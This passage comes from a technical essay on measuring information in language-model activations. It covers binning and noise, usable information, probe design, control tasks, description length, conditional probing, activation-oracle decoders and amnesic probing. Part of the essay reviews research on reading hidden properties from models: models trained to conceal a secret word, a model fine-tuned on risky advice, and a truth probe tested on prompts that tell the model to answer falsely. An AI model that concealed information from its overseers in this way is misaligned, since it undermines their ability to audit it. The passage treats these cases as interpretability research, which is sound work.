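which is the entropy of the binned activations. It is high when the activations are spread over many bins and low when they crowd into a few. During training, inputs of the same class moved closer together, more of them shared a bin, and the entropy fell. The curves recorded clustering. With small enough bins they approach a flat line at 12 bits.

Goldfeld and colleagues show the mechanism in a single tanh neuron with a little noise added to its output. The neuron takes one of four inputs, −3, −1, 1 or 3, and must learn to separate 3 from the others. Its weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same output and I(X; h) is 0. As the weight grows, the outputs spread apart, and if the noise is small enough, I(X; h) comes close to 2 bits. Then the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 converge near −1. I(X; h) falls to about 1.5 bits when two of them have merged and to 0.81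 bits when all three have.

The evidence also went against the claim about new examples. Goldfeld and colleagues retrained Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network with noise and with a penalty that kept the weights from pushing the units to their extremes. Compression disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. In the version that did compress, test loss rose late in training while compression continued. Results from one small network can't settle how compression relates to performance on new examples in general, but they show that a network can do well on new examples without compressing.

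### Adding noise

To fix this problem, Goldfeld and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to every hidden unit, both during and after training. Nearby activations then overlap, so even an ideal decoder sometimes confuses them, and I(X; h) depends on what the network has learned.

It also depends on β, the amount of noise the researcher adds. In the single neuron, when β is small, the mutual information rises and then falls, so the neuron compresses its input. When β is large, the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 are never distinguishable. The mutual information rises as the neuron learns to separate them from 3 and never falls, so there is no compression.

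Measuring the network's performance can rule out heavy noise, but it doesn't settle the choice between β = 0.05, β = 0.1 and no noise. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, Goldfeld and colleagues counted about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 at β = 0.1, 86 at β = 0.2 and 2,200 at β = 0.5. They also report sometimes using more noise than was best for the network, because estimating mutual information takes more samples when the noise is weaker. One error bound for the small network required 4 billion samples, but they used 4 million after checking that the estimate had stabilized.

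The shape of the noise matters as well. Bell added noise to activations of language models in order to hide the prompts, and measured how often a decoder could still pick the right prompt from a list of candidates. The cost of the noise is the change in the model's next-token probabilities. For a small change δ in the activation this cost, measured as a KL divergence, is on average about

½ δᵀFδ

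where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. In Mistral-7B, noise confined to 128 well-chosen directions reduced the success rate to 7%, while other shapes of noise with the same cost left it at 93–95%. The 7% was for a decoder that ranked candidates by ordinary distance. A decoder that knew the shape of the noise could ignore the noisy directions, and it succeeded every time. Mutual information always assumes the second kind of decoder, so noise of this shape would repair very little.

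Bell's broader result is a more serious problem for this approach, because none of 1,536 combinations of noise shape and size achieved even moderate privacy while keeping the model moderately useful. Noise weak enough to leave a language model working tends to leave its prompts identifiable, in which case I(X; h) is still close to H(X). Bell got a better trade-off from a differently designed transformer that he trained from scratch, but it predicted text less well.

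### Quantized networks and stated bin widths

The other repairs round the activations instead. The precision at which the model runs is a natural first choice because it is already set. But von Strauss found no collisions at 16 bits, so I(X; h) still equaled H(X) on those prompts.

Coarser rounding comes in two kinds, which give different results. The first is rounding a model's weights. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded weights to 8 and 4 bits and again found no collisions. Rounding the weights produces a different network, whose activations can still take very many values. The smallest distances between activations grew. They write that quantization more than doubles these distances, and their figures support this for 8-bit weights, but with 4-bit weights the factor was between 1.5 and 2.1. SIPIT also recovered all 50 test prompts from each of two models with 4-bit weights.

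One can also round the activations themselves, which is what von Strauss did after running the models as usual. With 8 bits per number there were still no collisions. With 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding to steps of size s moves each of d numbers by at most s/2, and so moves the whole activation by at most √d · s/2. If m is the smallest distance between two activations, no collision can occur as long as

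s < m/√d

Von Strauss set the rounding step from the largest value that occurred in the layer, so a single extreme value makes the rounding coarser for every value. He notes that clipping such values could reduce the distortion. The number of collisions therefore depends partly on the rounding rule.

Stating a bin width fixes the problem in the same way, but the researcher openly chooses the width instead of attributing it to the hardware. Recording each unit as on or off uses two bins. This is coarse for one unit, but the number of possible patterns doubles with each unit added to the layer. Goldfeld and colleagues used two bins per unit in their digit classifier and still found nearly the maximum entropy for 10,000 images, at every layer and throughout training, because almost every image had its own pattern of ons and offs. A layer of 768 units, such as BERT's, has 2⁷⁶⁸ possible patterns,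 so two bins per unit would probably bring back the original problem.

With bins or noise of a fixed size, we also lose an attractive property of mutual information, its invariance under reversible changes to h. Multiplying a layer's activations by ten and dividing the weights applied to them by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it makes the bins ten times finer relative to the activations, so the measured information can go up.

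A figure such as "0.8 bits about number at layer 12" is therefore incomplete without the noise level or bin width, since a different choice could give a different figure for the same network. The least arbitrary choice would be to blur the activation as much as the downstream part of the network does, so that differences count only if the rest of the network responds to them. Bell's matrix F is one way to measure this for small changes. But the definition would then depend on how the rest of the network responds to the activation, as well as on the activation itself. The alternative is to leave the activation as it is and restrict the decoder.

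## Information that a given decoder can extract

An encrypted message can carry as much mutual information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because an adversary with unlimited computing power could break the cipher. Cryptographers therefore assume that the decoder is an adversary with limited computing power and ask what that adversary could learn. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) built a measure of information on the same assumption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*.

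### Usable information

The measure starts from a set of decoders, V, which Xu and colleagues call a predictive family. In interpretability, V might contain every linear probe, the simple kind that turns weighted sums of an activation's numbers into probabilities. Each decoder f in V takes either an activation h or a blank input ∅, and returns a probability for each value of the property Z. The definitions follow Shannon's:

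H_V(Z) = min E[−log₂ f[∅](Z)]

H_V(Z | h) = min E[−log₂ f[h](Z)]

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

E is the average over inputs, and each minimum is over the decoders in V. (Strictly it is an infimum, since V may have no best decoder.) The quantity in square brackets is the decoder's loss. A decoder that gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 3.32 bits. Usable information, or V-information, is how much access to the activation lowers the best average loss that V can achieve.

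Xu and colleagues impose one condition on V. For any probabilities that a decoder in V can output, V must also contain a decoder that outputs them whatever the input. Usable information therefore can't be negative, because V always contains decoders that ignore the activation. Ordinary probes meet the condition because setting their weights to zero makes them ignore the input.

If V contains every function, the best decoder outputs the true probability of each value given the activation, and usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller V the two can differ completely. Suppose two units indicate number together, and the four combinations are equally likely:

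| Unit A | Unit B | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | plural |
| off | off | plural |
| on | off | singular |
| off | on | singular |

The mutual information between units A and B together and the subject's number is 1 bit. But each unit is on for half of the plural subjects and half of the singular ones, and the linear probe with the lowest average loss gives each answer a probability of one half. A linear probe can get three of the four on/off combinations right, but its loss on the fourth outweighs the gain. The usable information for linear probes is therefore 0 bits. If the next layer has a unit that turns on whenever A and B agree, a linear probe can read number from that unit, and the usable information is 1 bit.

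Computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. Someone with unlimited computation could recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with, say, the topic of the message. But if V, the class of allowed decoders, contains only ordinary language-processing programs, the encrypted text has almost no usable information about the topic, and decrypting it increases that amount.

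Computation can increase the information that a given set of decoders, V, can extract. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, deny that it is one, because computation only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly verbal. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, which decryption leaves unchanged, and usable information is a different quantity. A weaker version holds for usable information. A processing step cannot increase what V can extract if the step followed by any decoder in V is also a decoder in V. For example, a linear step followed by a linear probe is itself a linear probe. When a linear probe does better at a later layer of a transformer, the improvement must therefore come from a nonlinear step or from other token positions.

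Usable information is also asymmetric. In the example above, a linear classifier given the subject's number can narrow the four combinations of units to two, which is 1 bit, but the usable information from the units about the number was 0. Xu and colleagues point to one-way functions, which much of cryptography relies on. These are easy to compute, but nobody knows an efficient way to invert them.

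A claim about usable information can fail a test, unlike a claim about mutual information in a network that gives every prompt its own activation. "Layer 12 has information about number that linear probes can use" is false if the best linear probe does no better than one that ignores the activation. Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of estimating usable information from samples. For typical families, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples, so four times as many examples roughly halve it. The proof assumes that one has found the best decoder for the sample. Training does find it for linear probes, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) acknowledges that this isn't guaranteed when V consists of large neural networks, so a low score for a large V may only mean that training went badly.

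### A successful probe exists

Harding reaches a similar definition from philosophy. In this definition, a pattern of activations bears information about Z if and only if one can find a successful probe for Z, meaning one whose average loss on unseen examples is below some threshold.

A probe can meet a loss threshold without using the activation. If only 10% of subjects are plural, a probe that always gives "plural" a probability of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.469 bits, so it would count as successful under a threshold of half a bit. Harding notes that the amount of information a given loss guarantees depends on the entropy of Z. Usable information accounts for this by subtracting the loss from H_V(Z).

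Harding's criterion also sets no limit on the probe. Since most left-to-right language models give each prompt a different activation, a powerful enough probe with enough training data would succeed for almost any property one can work out from the prompt. Without further restrictions, the criterion is nearly as permissive as mutual information.

Harding also considers what it could mean for a single activation to carry information. A single activation has no mutual information with anything, but people do say that this activation, for this sentence, indicates a plural subject. Her answer is that individual messages are informative only relative to a decoding scheme. Once one has fixed a probe g, the activation h(x) bears this much information:

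−H(g(h(x)))

The negative entropy of the probe's predicted probabilities measures how confident the probe is, but not whether its answer is correct. For a property with two values, it ranges from −1 bit, when the probe gives both values equal probability, to 0, when it gives one value a probability of 1. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, the negative entropy is −0.469 bits whether or not the subject is plural.

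Pointwise V-information, which Frey and Ethayarajh use, does depend on the true answer z:

PVI(h → z) = −log₂ g[∅](z) + log₂ g′[h](z)

Here g is the best decoder in V without the activation, and g′ is the best one with it. Suppose singular and plural subjects are equally common. A probe that assigns "plural" a probability of 0.9 then scores 0.85 bits if the subject is plural and −2.32 bits if it is singular. If the probe is right nine times out of ten, the average is 0.531 bits, which is the usable information. A negative score means that g gave the correct answer a higher probability than g′ did for that sentence. The score of a single activation depends on the probe and its training data.

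Harding also asks what probes are for. We know every multiplication that the downstream part of a network performs, but this doesn't tell us how it handles number, because it never outputs an explicit guess about number that we could inspect. Harding suggests treating probes as proxies, or stand-ins, for the ways in which the downstream part could decode the property. Only some probes are plausible stand-ins. She proposes two constraints, both of which she treats as open to revision:

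- The probe should be linear.
- No smaller probe of the same type should be at least as successful.

Probes can also help researchers decide which layers to study. If simple probes for number succeed only at layers 5 to 8, those layers are the natural place for further experiments. Harding points out that this is a separate use of probes, since a researcher might choose a very simple linear probe to find promising layers while believing that the network itself decodes number nonlinearly.

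### Control tasks

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy may come from what it learned in training rather than from any grammatical structure in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with ELMo, an early model whose vector for each word depends on the surrounding sentence. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

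For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Knowing grammar doesn't help with random tags. A probe has to recognize the word and remember its tag, and it can only guess at words that it didn't see in training. They then trained the same kinds of probes on both tasks and called the difference in accuracy the probe's selectivity:

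| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe's 97.3% is weak evidence of grammatical structure, because such a probe can score nearly as high by memorizing words. The linear probe can memorize much less. Hewitt and Liang also found that dropout, a popular way of restraining probes by randomly switching off some of their units during training, did not reliably help.

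Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The probe may therefore be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe could learn the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method, which queries the language model with prompts instead of training a classifier on activations, reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags. By that measure it seemed the least selective of the methods compared, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper argues that if the probe alone learned the random tags, it should learn them from any representations. This objection is sound because an activation that identifies the word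 carries full mutual information about any tag that depends only on the word, including a random one. Accuracy on random tags therefore measures how easily a family of probes can recognize words in the activations and memorize their tags, which depends on both the probe and the activations.

Harding interprets control tasks as a way to narrow down which probes could plausibly stand in for the downstream part of the model, assuming that part couldn't be working by memorization. The assumption is reasonable for grammar in general but less safe for particular words, because a language model has to store somewhere that "sheep" can be plural and "cow" can't.

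### Description length

Controlling memorization by hand means trying different probe sizes and amounts of training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for both in bits. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the correct tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, the message length would be the probe's total loss on the tags. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice must also use bits to convey it.

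One way is to send the probe's weights first and the tags afterwards. This is the variational code, and its length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | hᵢ)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the probe. It measures how far the distribution of the trained weights, β, is from a distribution α that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send. The second term is the number of bits needed to send the tags, averaged over the uncertainty about the weights.

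The online code avoids sending the weights:

1. Alice sends the first small portion of tags without any probe, at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits per tag.
2. She and Bob each train the same probe, from the same starting point, on the tags sent so far.
3. Alice uses this probe to compress the next portion, and they repeat the process until Bob has all the tags.

If a few examples are enough to learn the rule, nearly all of the tags are cheap to send. Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

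| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, where word vectors don't depend on context, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its selectivity, as Hewitt and Liang measure it, is negative. But the real tags still take far fewer bits to encode, so a simpler rule connects them to the activations. At layer 1, the two accuracies are within 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits.

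Description length penalizes probes that owe their accuracy to their size or to a large training set. Voita and Titov report that it was stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy was not. It still requires choosing V, the kind of probe that Alice and Bob will train. Unlike usable information, it also measures how many examples are needed to find a good decoder.

### Conditional probing

A selective probe with a short description may still extract information that was available before the network processed the input. The form of the word "keys" shows that it is plural, so a probe that finds its grammatical number at layer 12 may only be detecting the word itself. Researchers often control for this by probing a baseline, such as the word vectors that enter the first layer, and subtracting its score from the later layer's score.

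Subtracting the baseline can badly understate what a layer adds. Suppose 90% of nouns show their number by their form, 10% are like "sheep", and singular and plural are equally common in both groups. The word itself, which is the baseline, then provides 0.9 bits about number. A layer that records number only for nouns like "sheep", inferred from context, and is blank for the rest provides 0.1 bits. Subtraction gives −0.8 bits, even though the layer provides exactly the information the word lacks.

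Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the probe both sources at once. With B as the baseline, they measure

I_V(h → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, h)

In practice, one probe trains on the baseline joined to the activation, and another trains on the baseline joined to a row of zeros. The difference in their losses is the information the activation adds. For the imaginary layer, this is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 bits, the correct amount.

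In ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits about coarse part-of-speech tags at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, about half the apparent decline. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar effect in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Simple subtraction had suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. But only the part already available in the word vectors fades, while the part that depends on context persists much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the word vectors did not change the trend.

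### Confounds

Random tags don't protect against a confound, meaning another property that correlates with Z in the dataset. In the earlier agreement prompts, the two nouns always differ in number, so a probe that read only the second noun's number would score perfectly. It would also look selective, because random tags break the link between the tag and the second noun too. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

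Conditional probing can help if the researcher has thought of the confound and uses it as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to datasets. With a small language model as V, tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither contained 0.649 bits of usable information about the label. A list of offensive words alone contained 0.563 bits, so a decoder could score well on this dataset while detecting little else.

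Control tasks can also test for a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will make the model succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, so that a probe can succeed only by reading the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so that position still helps predict the labels but other differences between activations do not. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, so position alone does not explain their scores. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average gap was 0.284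 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, two open language models.

In another case, a confound explained nearly all of a decoder's accuracy. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on biographies of invented people, then used a decoder to read each person's country of origin from the model's activations. The decoder, which was a language model rather than a small classifier, was right 72% of the time, but the countries in this dataset matched what the names would suggest. When Li and colleagues trained the model on biographies with the attributes shuffled among the names, the decoder's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers for that model agreed better with the original, unshuffled biographies than with what the model had learned. The decoder had probably extracted little more than the name from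 the activations and guessed the country from it.

### Who chooses V?

Usable information depends on V, the set of allowed decoders, so a claim about it is only as interesting as the choice of V. Most researchers choose linear probes, and the control tasks show that these have the advantage of being less able to memorize. When a linear probe succeeds, most of the processing that makes the property accessible must have happened before the probe.

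A second defence of linear probes is that they resemble what the network does next. In a transformer, the next layer begins by normalizing the activation and multiplying it by weight matrices, so anything it uses must pass through weighted sums. Harding cites evidence that even highly nonlinear networks may decode many properties linearly. She also suggests treating only the next layer as downstream, which would reduce the number of plausible stand-ins for the downstream computation.

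A linear probe only partly resembles the next layer. The next layer applies nonlinear steps to its weighted sums, so it could compute whether units A and B agree in the earlier example, which no linear probe can do. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the network uses. It can also find information that the network doesn't use, because it can read directions that don't affect the next layer, such as a direction that the layer's weights multiply by zero.

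Some critics favour complex probes, arguing that a network may encode useful properties nonlinearly and that a simple probe would miss them. Others recommend testing a range of probes from simple to complex, or building V from the network's own weights. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which V is correct. They regard the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, which researchers should justify on grounds other than the probe's score.

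Critics are right that the analyst chooses V, but the analyst also chose the noise level and the bin width, so mutual information depended on the analyst too. Linear probes have a practical advantage over bins, because multiplying a layer's activations by ten doesn't change the result. The probe can divide its weights by ten, unless its training penalizes large weights. A statement such as "0.8 bits about number at layer 12, for linear probes, on these sentences" is complete, and another researcher can check it. Whether linear probes are good stand-ins for the rest of the network is a separate empirical question that can't be settled with probe scores.

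### Decoders that answer in words

A decoder can also be a large language model, the opposite extreme from a linear probe. In 2024 Pan and colleagues proposed LatentQA, the task of answering questions in ordinary language about a model's activations. They trained a decoder on conversations in which an assistant follows hidden instructions, for example to talk like a pirate. The decoder receives activations from the conversation and questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

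Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders more broadly, on about a million examples. Besides the questions from LatentQA, their training data included yes/no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive, and exercises in predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations. To feed in an activation v, they add it to the decoder's own activation h at a placeholder token:

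h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The division by ‖v‖ means that the decoder sees only the direction of v and not its length.

The V of such a decoder is very large. The decoder can reconstruct the prompt from the activations and then answer from that text, and it can also draw on all of its world knowledge. Li and colleagues tested both possibilities.

One existing benchmark contains questions such as which currency a country uses. A decoder trained on LatentQA and reading Llama 3.1's activations answered 64% of them correctly on average. Llama 3.1 also got 64% when given the input text and the question but no activations. For Ministral, another open model, the scores were 61% with activations and 68% with text alone. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that the decoder extracted any information beyond what was in the input text.

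Next, they trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15, and passed only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama 3.1. Llama got 82% on currencies, where the decoder reading layer 15 directly got 78%, and 76% on athletes' sports, where the decoder got 83%. The activations contain enough of the text to explain most of the decoder's success, although this doesn't prove that the decoder works by reconstructing the text.

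Li and colleagues used invented people to test whether the decoder was relying on its own knowledge. When they made up both the names and the attributes, so that nothing about a name hinted at the answer, the decoder got 0% on all six attributes, even though the model under study had learned these facts and could output them. They then trained the decoder on made-up people and gave it activations from a model that had not learned about them. The decoder still got between 12% and 45% of the attributes right, though lucky guesses may account for part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. When both models had learned the facts, the decoder got only 15% to 33%, and a linear probe did about as well, with 18% to 38%.

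Karvonen and colleagues tested their decoders on secrets that do not appear in the input. They used 20 versions of the open language model Gemma 2 9B, each of which other researchers had trained to give hints about its own secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without ever saying it. The decoder had not been trained on activations from any of these versions, and the prompts did not contain the words. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the models' internals. The decoder could not have found the words by reconstructing the prompt, and with general knowledge alone it could only have guessed them by luck. On a different task, where models follow a secret instruction, the decoder scored 59% against 52%. This is weaker evidence because the prompt does contain the instruction, in an encoded form that a decoder could in principle reverse.

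They also gave the decoder differences between activations. They ran the same harmless prompt through an original model and a version trained on, for instance, risky financial advice, then subtracted one activation from the other. This removes much of what comes from the prompt alone. The decoder could often identify the kind of advice, about as well as existing methods.

These tests rule out the simplest explanations in particular cases, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that text reconstruction still makes such decoders hard to evaluate. The paper also criticizes the tasks that involve predicting nearby tokens. Those tasks reward a decoder for recovering text it was not shown, and this ability makes its other answers hard to interpret.

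### Facts that never vary within one model

In the version of Gemma whose secret word is "moon", the word is the same for every prompt, so its entropy is zero and the model's activations carry 0 bits about it. Usable information is also 0 bits for any V that includes the decoder that always answers "moon". In this sense, the model's activations do not carry information about its secret word, even if a decoder reads the word from them every time, and no choice of decoder can solve this problem.

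The sentence makes sense over a set of models. If we pick one of the 20 versions at random and then a prompt, the secret word has an entropy of log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits, which knowing an activation may reduce. Given the decoder's 21% accuracy, Fano's inequality, adjusted for guesses that are not among the 20 words, sets a lower limit of about 0.17 bits on the information the activations carry. They may carry far more, since this calculation ignores any information in wrong guesses that narrow down the answer. The figure depends on which models are in the set, just as a figure for grammatical number depends on which sentences are used.

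The same applies to Li and colleagues' question of whether a description conveys anything beyond the input text. Within one model the prompt x determines the activation, so for any property Z

I(Z; h | x) = 0

Anyone who has the prompt and unlimited computing power learns nothing more from the activation. For a limited decoder, I_V(h → Z | x) can be positive, because the network may have computed something that the decoder couldn't compute from the prompt, as in the example where a later layer compares units A and B.

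Using mutual information to measure what a model has learned about an invented person's country requires a set of models trained on different pairings of names and countries. In any single model, each name is paired with one country, so an activation that identifies the name carries full mutual information about the country, even if the model has never seen the biographies. Across the set, the same name would be paired with different countries. Given the name, an activation could then carry information about the country only if it reflected the pairing its own model was trained on.

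## Information that the network itself uses

Shannon thought that only experiments could show whether people behave like ideal decoders, and the same is true of networks. Suppose a linear probe can read the grammatical number of a sentence's subject from layer 12 with 98% accuracy. The later layers receive the same activations, but they may extract as much of this information as the probe does, less, or none, and we can't find out which by improving the probe.

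### Probing a model's mistakes

One approach is to collect cases where the model answers wrongly and test whether a probe can still find the right answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small open language models prompts that assign "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with filler text in between, and then ask for KEY1. The filler repeats the wrong word a dozen times. With 256-token filler passages, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the right word first among about 50 candidates only 25.5% of the time.

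Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final layer's activations for half of the 800 prompts. They tested it on the prompts in the other half where the model had named a wrong candidate. The probe found the right word in 73.9% of these cases.

They then converted both accuracies into information. For M equally likely answers and an error rate ε, Fano's inequality gives a lower limit:

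I ≥ ln M − H(ε) − ε ln(M − 1)

Because the logarithms are natural, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Learning which of 50 equally likely words is the correct one provides ln 50 ≈ 3.91 nats of information.

| | Accuracy | Fano's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choice, all prompts | 25.5% | 0.45 nats |
| Probe, wrong answers only | 73.9% | 2.32 nats |

Karim and colleagues call the second figure a proxy because the formula assumes that all 50 words are equally likely. That is true of the prompts as a whole but may not be true of the ones the model got wrong. For example, if the model failed only when the right word was one of four, knowing the word would provide at most ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats of information, so no probe could provide 2.32 nats.

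The comparison has other weaknesses. The model's choices could contain much more information than 0.45 nats, which is only a lower limit. A model that always named the word after the right one on the list would never be right, but its answers would reveal the right word every time. The 2% chance level that Karim and colleagues use for the probe is also too low. Each prompt assigns only two words, so a probe that recognized both but couldn't match them to their keys would be right about half the time. The probe's accuracy of 73.9% is clearly better than that, but it fell to 39.0% with twice as much filler.

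### What the scores still contain

A language model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next word and usually writes the word with the highest score. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a counterexample to the idea that a wrong answer means the model lost the information on the way. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the final activation R simply equal Z. The scores for the answers "0" and "1" are

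S = (0, Z − 2)

The scores are 0 and −2 if Z is 0, and 0 and −1 if Z is 1. The first score is higher in both cases, so the model always answers "0" and is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe that reads R is right on every one of these errors. The information in the activation does reach the output even when the answer is wrong, because Z can be determined from the second score.

How much information the output contains depends on what one counts as the output:

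| Output | Information about Z |
|---|---|
| The highest-scoring answer | 0 bits |
| One answer drawn at random from the model's probabilities | 0.026 bits |
| The two scores | 1 bit |

(The middle figure follows from the probabilities that the scores imply for "1", which are 12% when Z is 0 and 27% when Z is 1.)

The quantity that would reveal a loss between the final activation and the scores is

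I(Z; R | S) = H(Z | S) − H(Z | R)

which is zero in the counterexample. To look for such a loss in a real model, one can train one decoder on the activations and another on the scores, then compare them on new prompts. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B, using prompts that assign six tasks to six entities and then ask about one of them. On the 193 prompts that the fully trained model got wrong, the average losses of the two decoders differed by 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162.

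This is weak evidence that nothing was lost, because both decoders performed near chance. Their accuracies were 14.0% and 18.1%, and picking one of the six tasks in the prompt at random would be right 16.7% of the time. The decoders had only 20 training examples for each possible answer, and the test prompts were worded differently from the training prompts.

Even a clear difference wouldn't show which information influences the model's answer. For that, one has to change the activation.

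### Harding's use criterion

Harding defines a network as using an activation's information about Z if the output would have been worse had the activation carried less of that information but otherwise stayed the same. To test this, she uses the probes that could plausibly stand in for the downstream part of the network. Let a be an intervention that turns an activation h(x) into a(h(x)). It must meet two conditions.

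The ablate condition says that every successful stand-in probe g for Z becomes less certain:

H(g(a(h(x)))) > H(g(h(x)))

The control condition says that for every other property Y, the predictions of every successful stand-in probe k for Y stay approximately the same:

KL(k(h(x)) ‖ k(a(h(x)))) ≈ 0

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. An intervention that meets both conditions is called an ablate intervention. The network uses the information about Z to perform a task on input x if and only if applying an ablate intervention to h(x) makes the output score worse on the task's own measure of quality.

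Harding's example is the sentence "The man with the children [MASK] at us", for which BERT correctly rates "waves" above "wave". Suppose a researcher removes information about number and BERT then rates both verbs equally. BERT may have been using that information, or the intervention may also have scrambled the information about which noun is the subject, which would also impair its choice of verb. The control condition rules out such false positives. False negatives occur when an intervention stops one probe from detecting number but the downstream part of the network can still use number information in another way. The ablate condition therefore covers every probe that could plausibly stand in for the downstream part.

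No experiment can check every probe and every property, so Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample, controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations, and keeping the change to the activation small. She also recommends comparing the side effects with those of random changes of the same size. The evidence that the network uses the information then comes in degrees, which she considers an advantage.

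Requiring that the output get worse excludes some cases of causal dependence. Harding mentions a model that seems to treat doctors as male when it works out who "she" refers to. If removing information about gender improved the answer, the model would not count as having used that information on that input, even though its answer depended on it.

### Amnesic probing

Probing studies between 2016 and 2019 produced what Barez and colleagues describe as a rich catalogue of the information present in activations. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests how much a model depends on a property by making it forget the property:

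1. Train a linear probe to predict Z from the activations.
2. Remove from every activation the component that the probe's weights respond to.
3. Train a new linear probe on what is left, remove that component too, and continue until further probes fail.
4. Run the rest of the network on the remaining activations and measure how much its performance drops.

Elazar and colleagues compared the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elazar and colleagues found that how well one can decode a property need not correlate with how much the model's task depends on it.

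Harding regards the removal step as an imperfect approximation to her ablate intervention. It defeats only linear probes, so a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property. It can also damage other properties whose directions overlap with the removed one. For example, if an activation is (2, 1), the number probe uses the direction (1, 0) and the tense probe uses (0.6, 0.8), then the tense probe's sum is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, which it converts into a probability of 0.88. Removing the number direction leaves (0, 1), which lowers the tense probe's sum to 0.8 and its probability to 0.69, even though the removal targeted only number.

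Canby and colleagues (2025) examined how reliable such interventions are. Tiwari and colleagues summarize the requirements as completeness with respect to the targeted property and selectivity with respect to everything else. Harding's two conditions are similar, but she requires only a reduction in the information about Z. If the output doesn't change, one needs to know that the removal was complete, since the network may be relying on whatever was left. If the output gets worse, a partial removal is enough, but one needs to know that it was selective.

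### A truth probe and the features behind it

Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe that uses the layer 20 activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to detect whether a statement is true. The probe scores a true statement higher than a false one 98% of the time. Their prompts instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly.

They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into 16,384 features, then ranked the features in two ways. One ranking measured how closely a feature's direction matches the probe's. The other measured how sensitive the model's answer is to small changes in the feature. The top 16 features of the two rankings had only two in common. Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features and counted how often the model's answer changed, and how far the probe's own reading moved:

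| What they removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | complete |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 40% |
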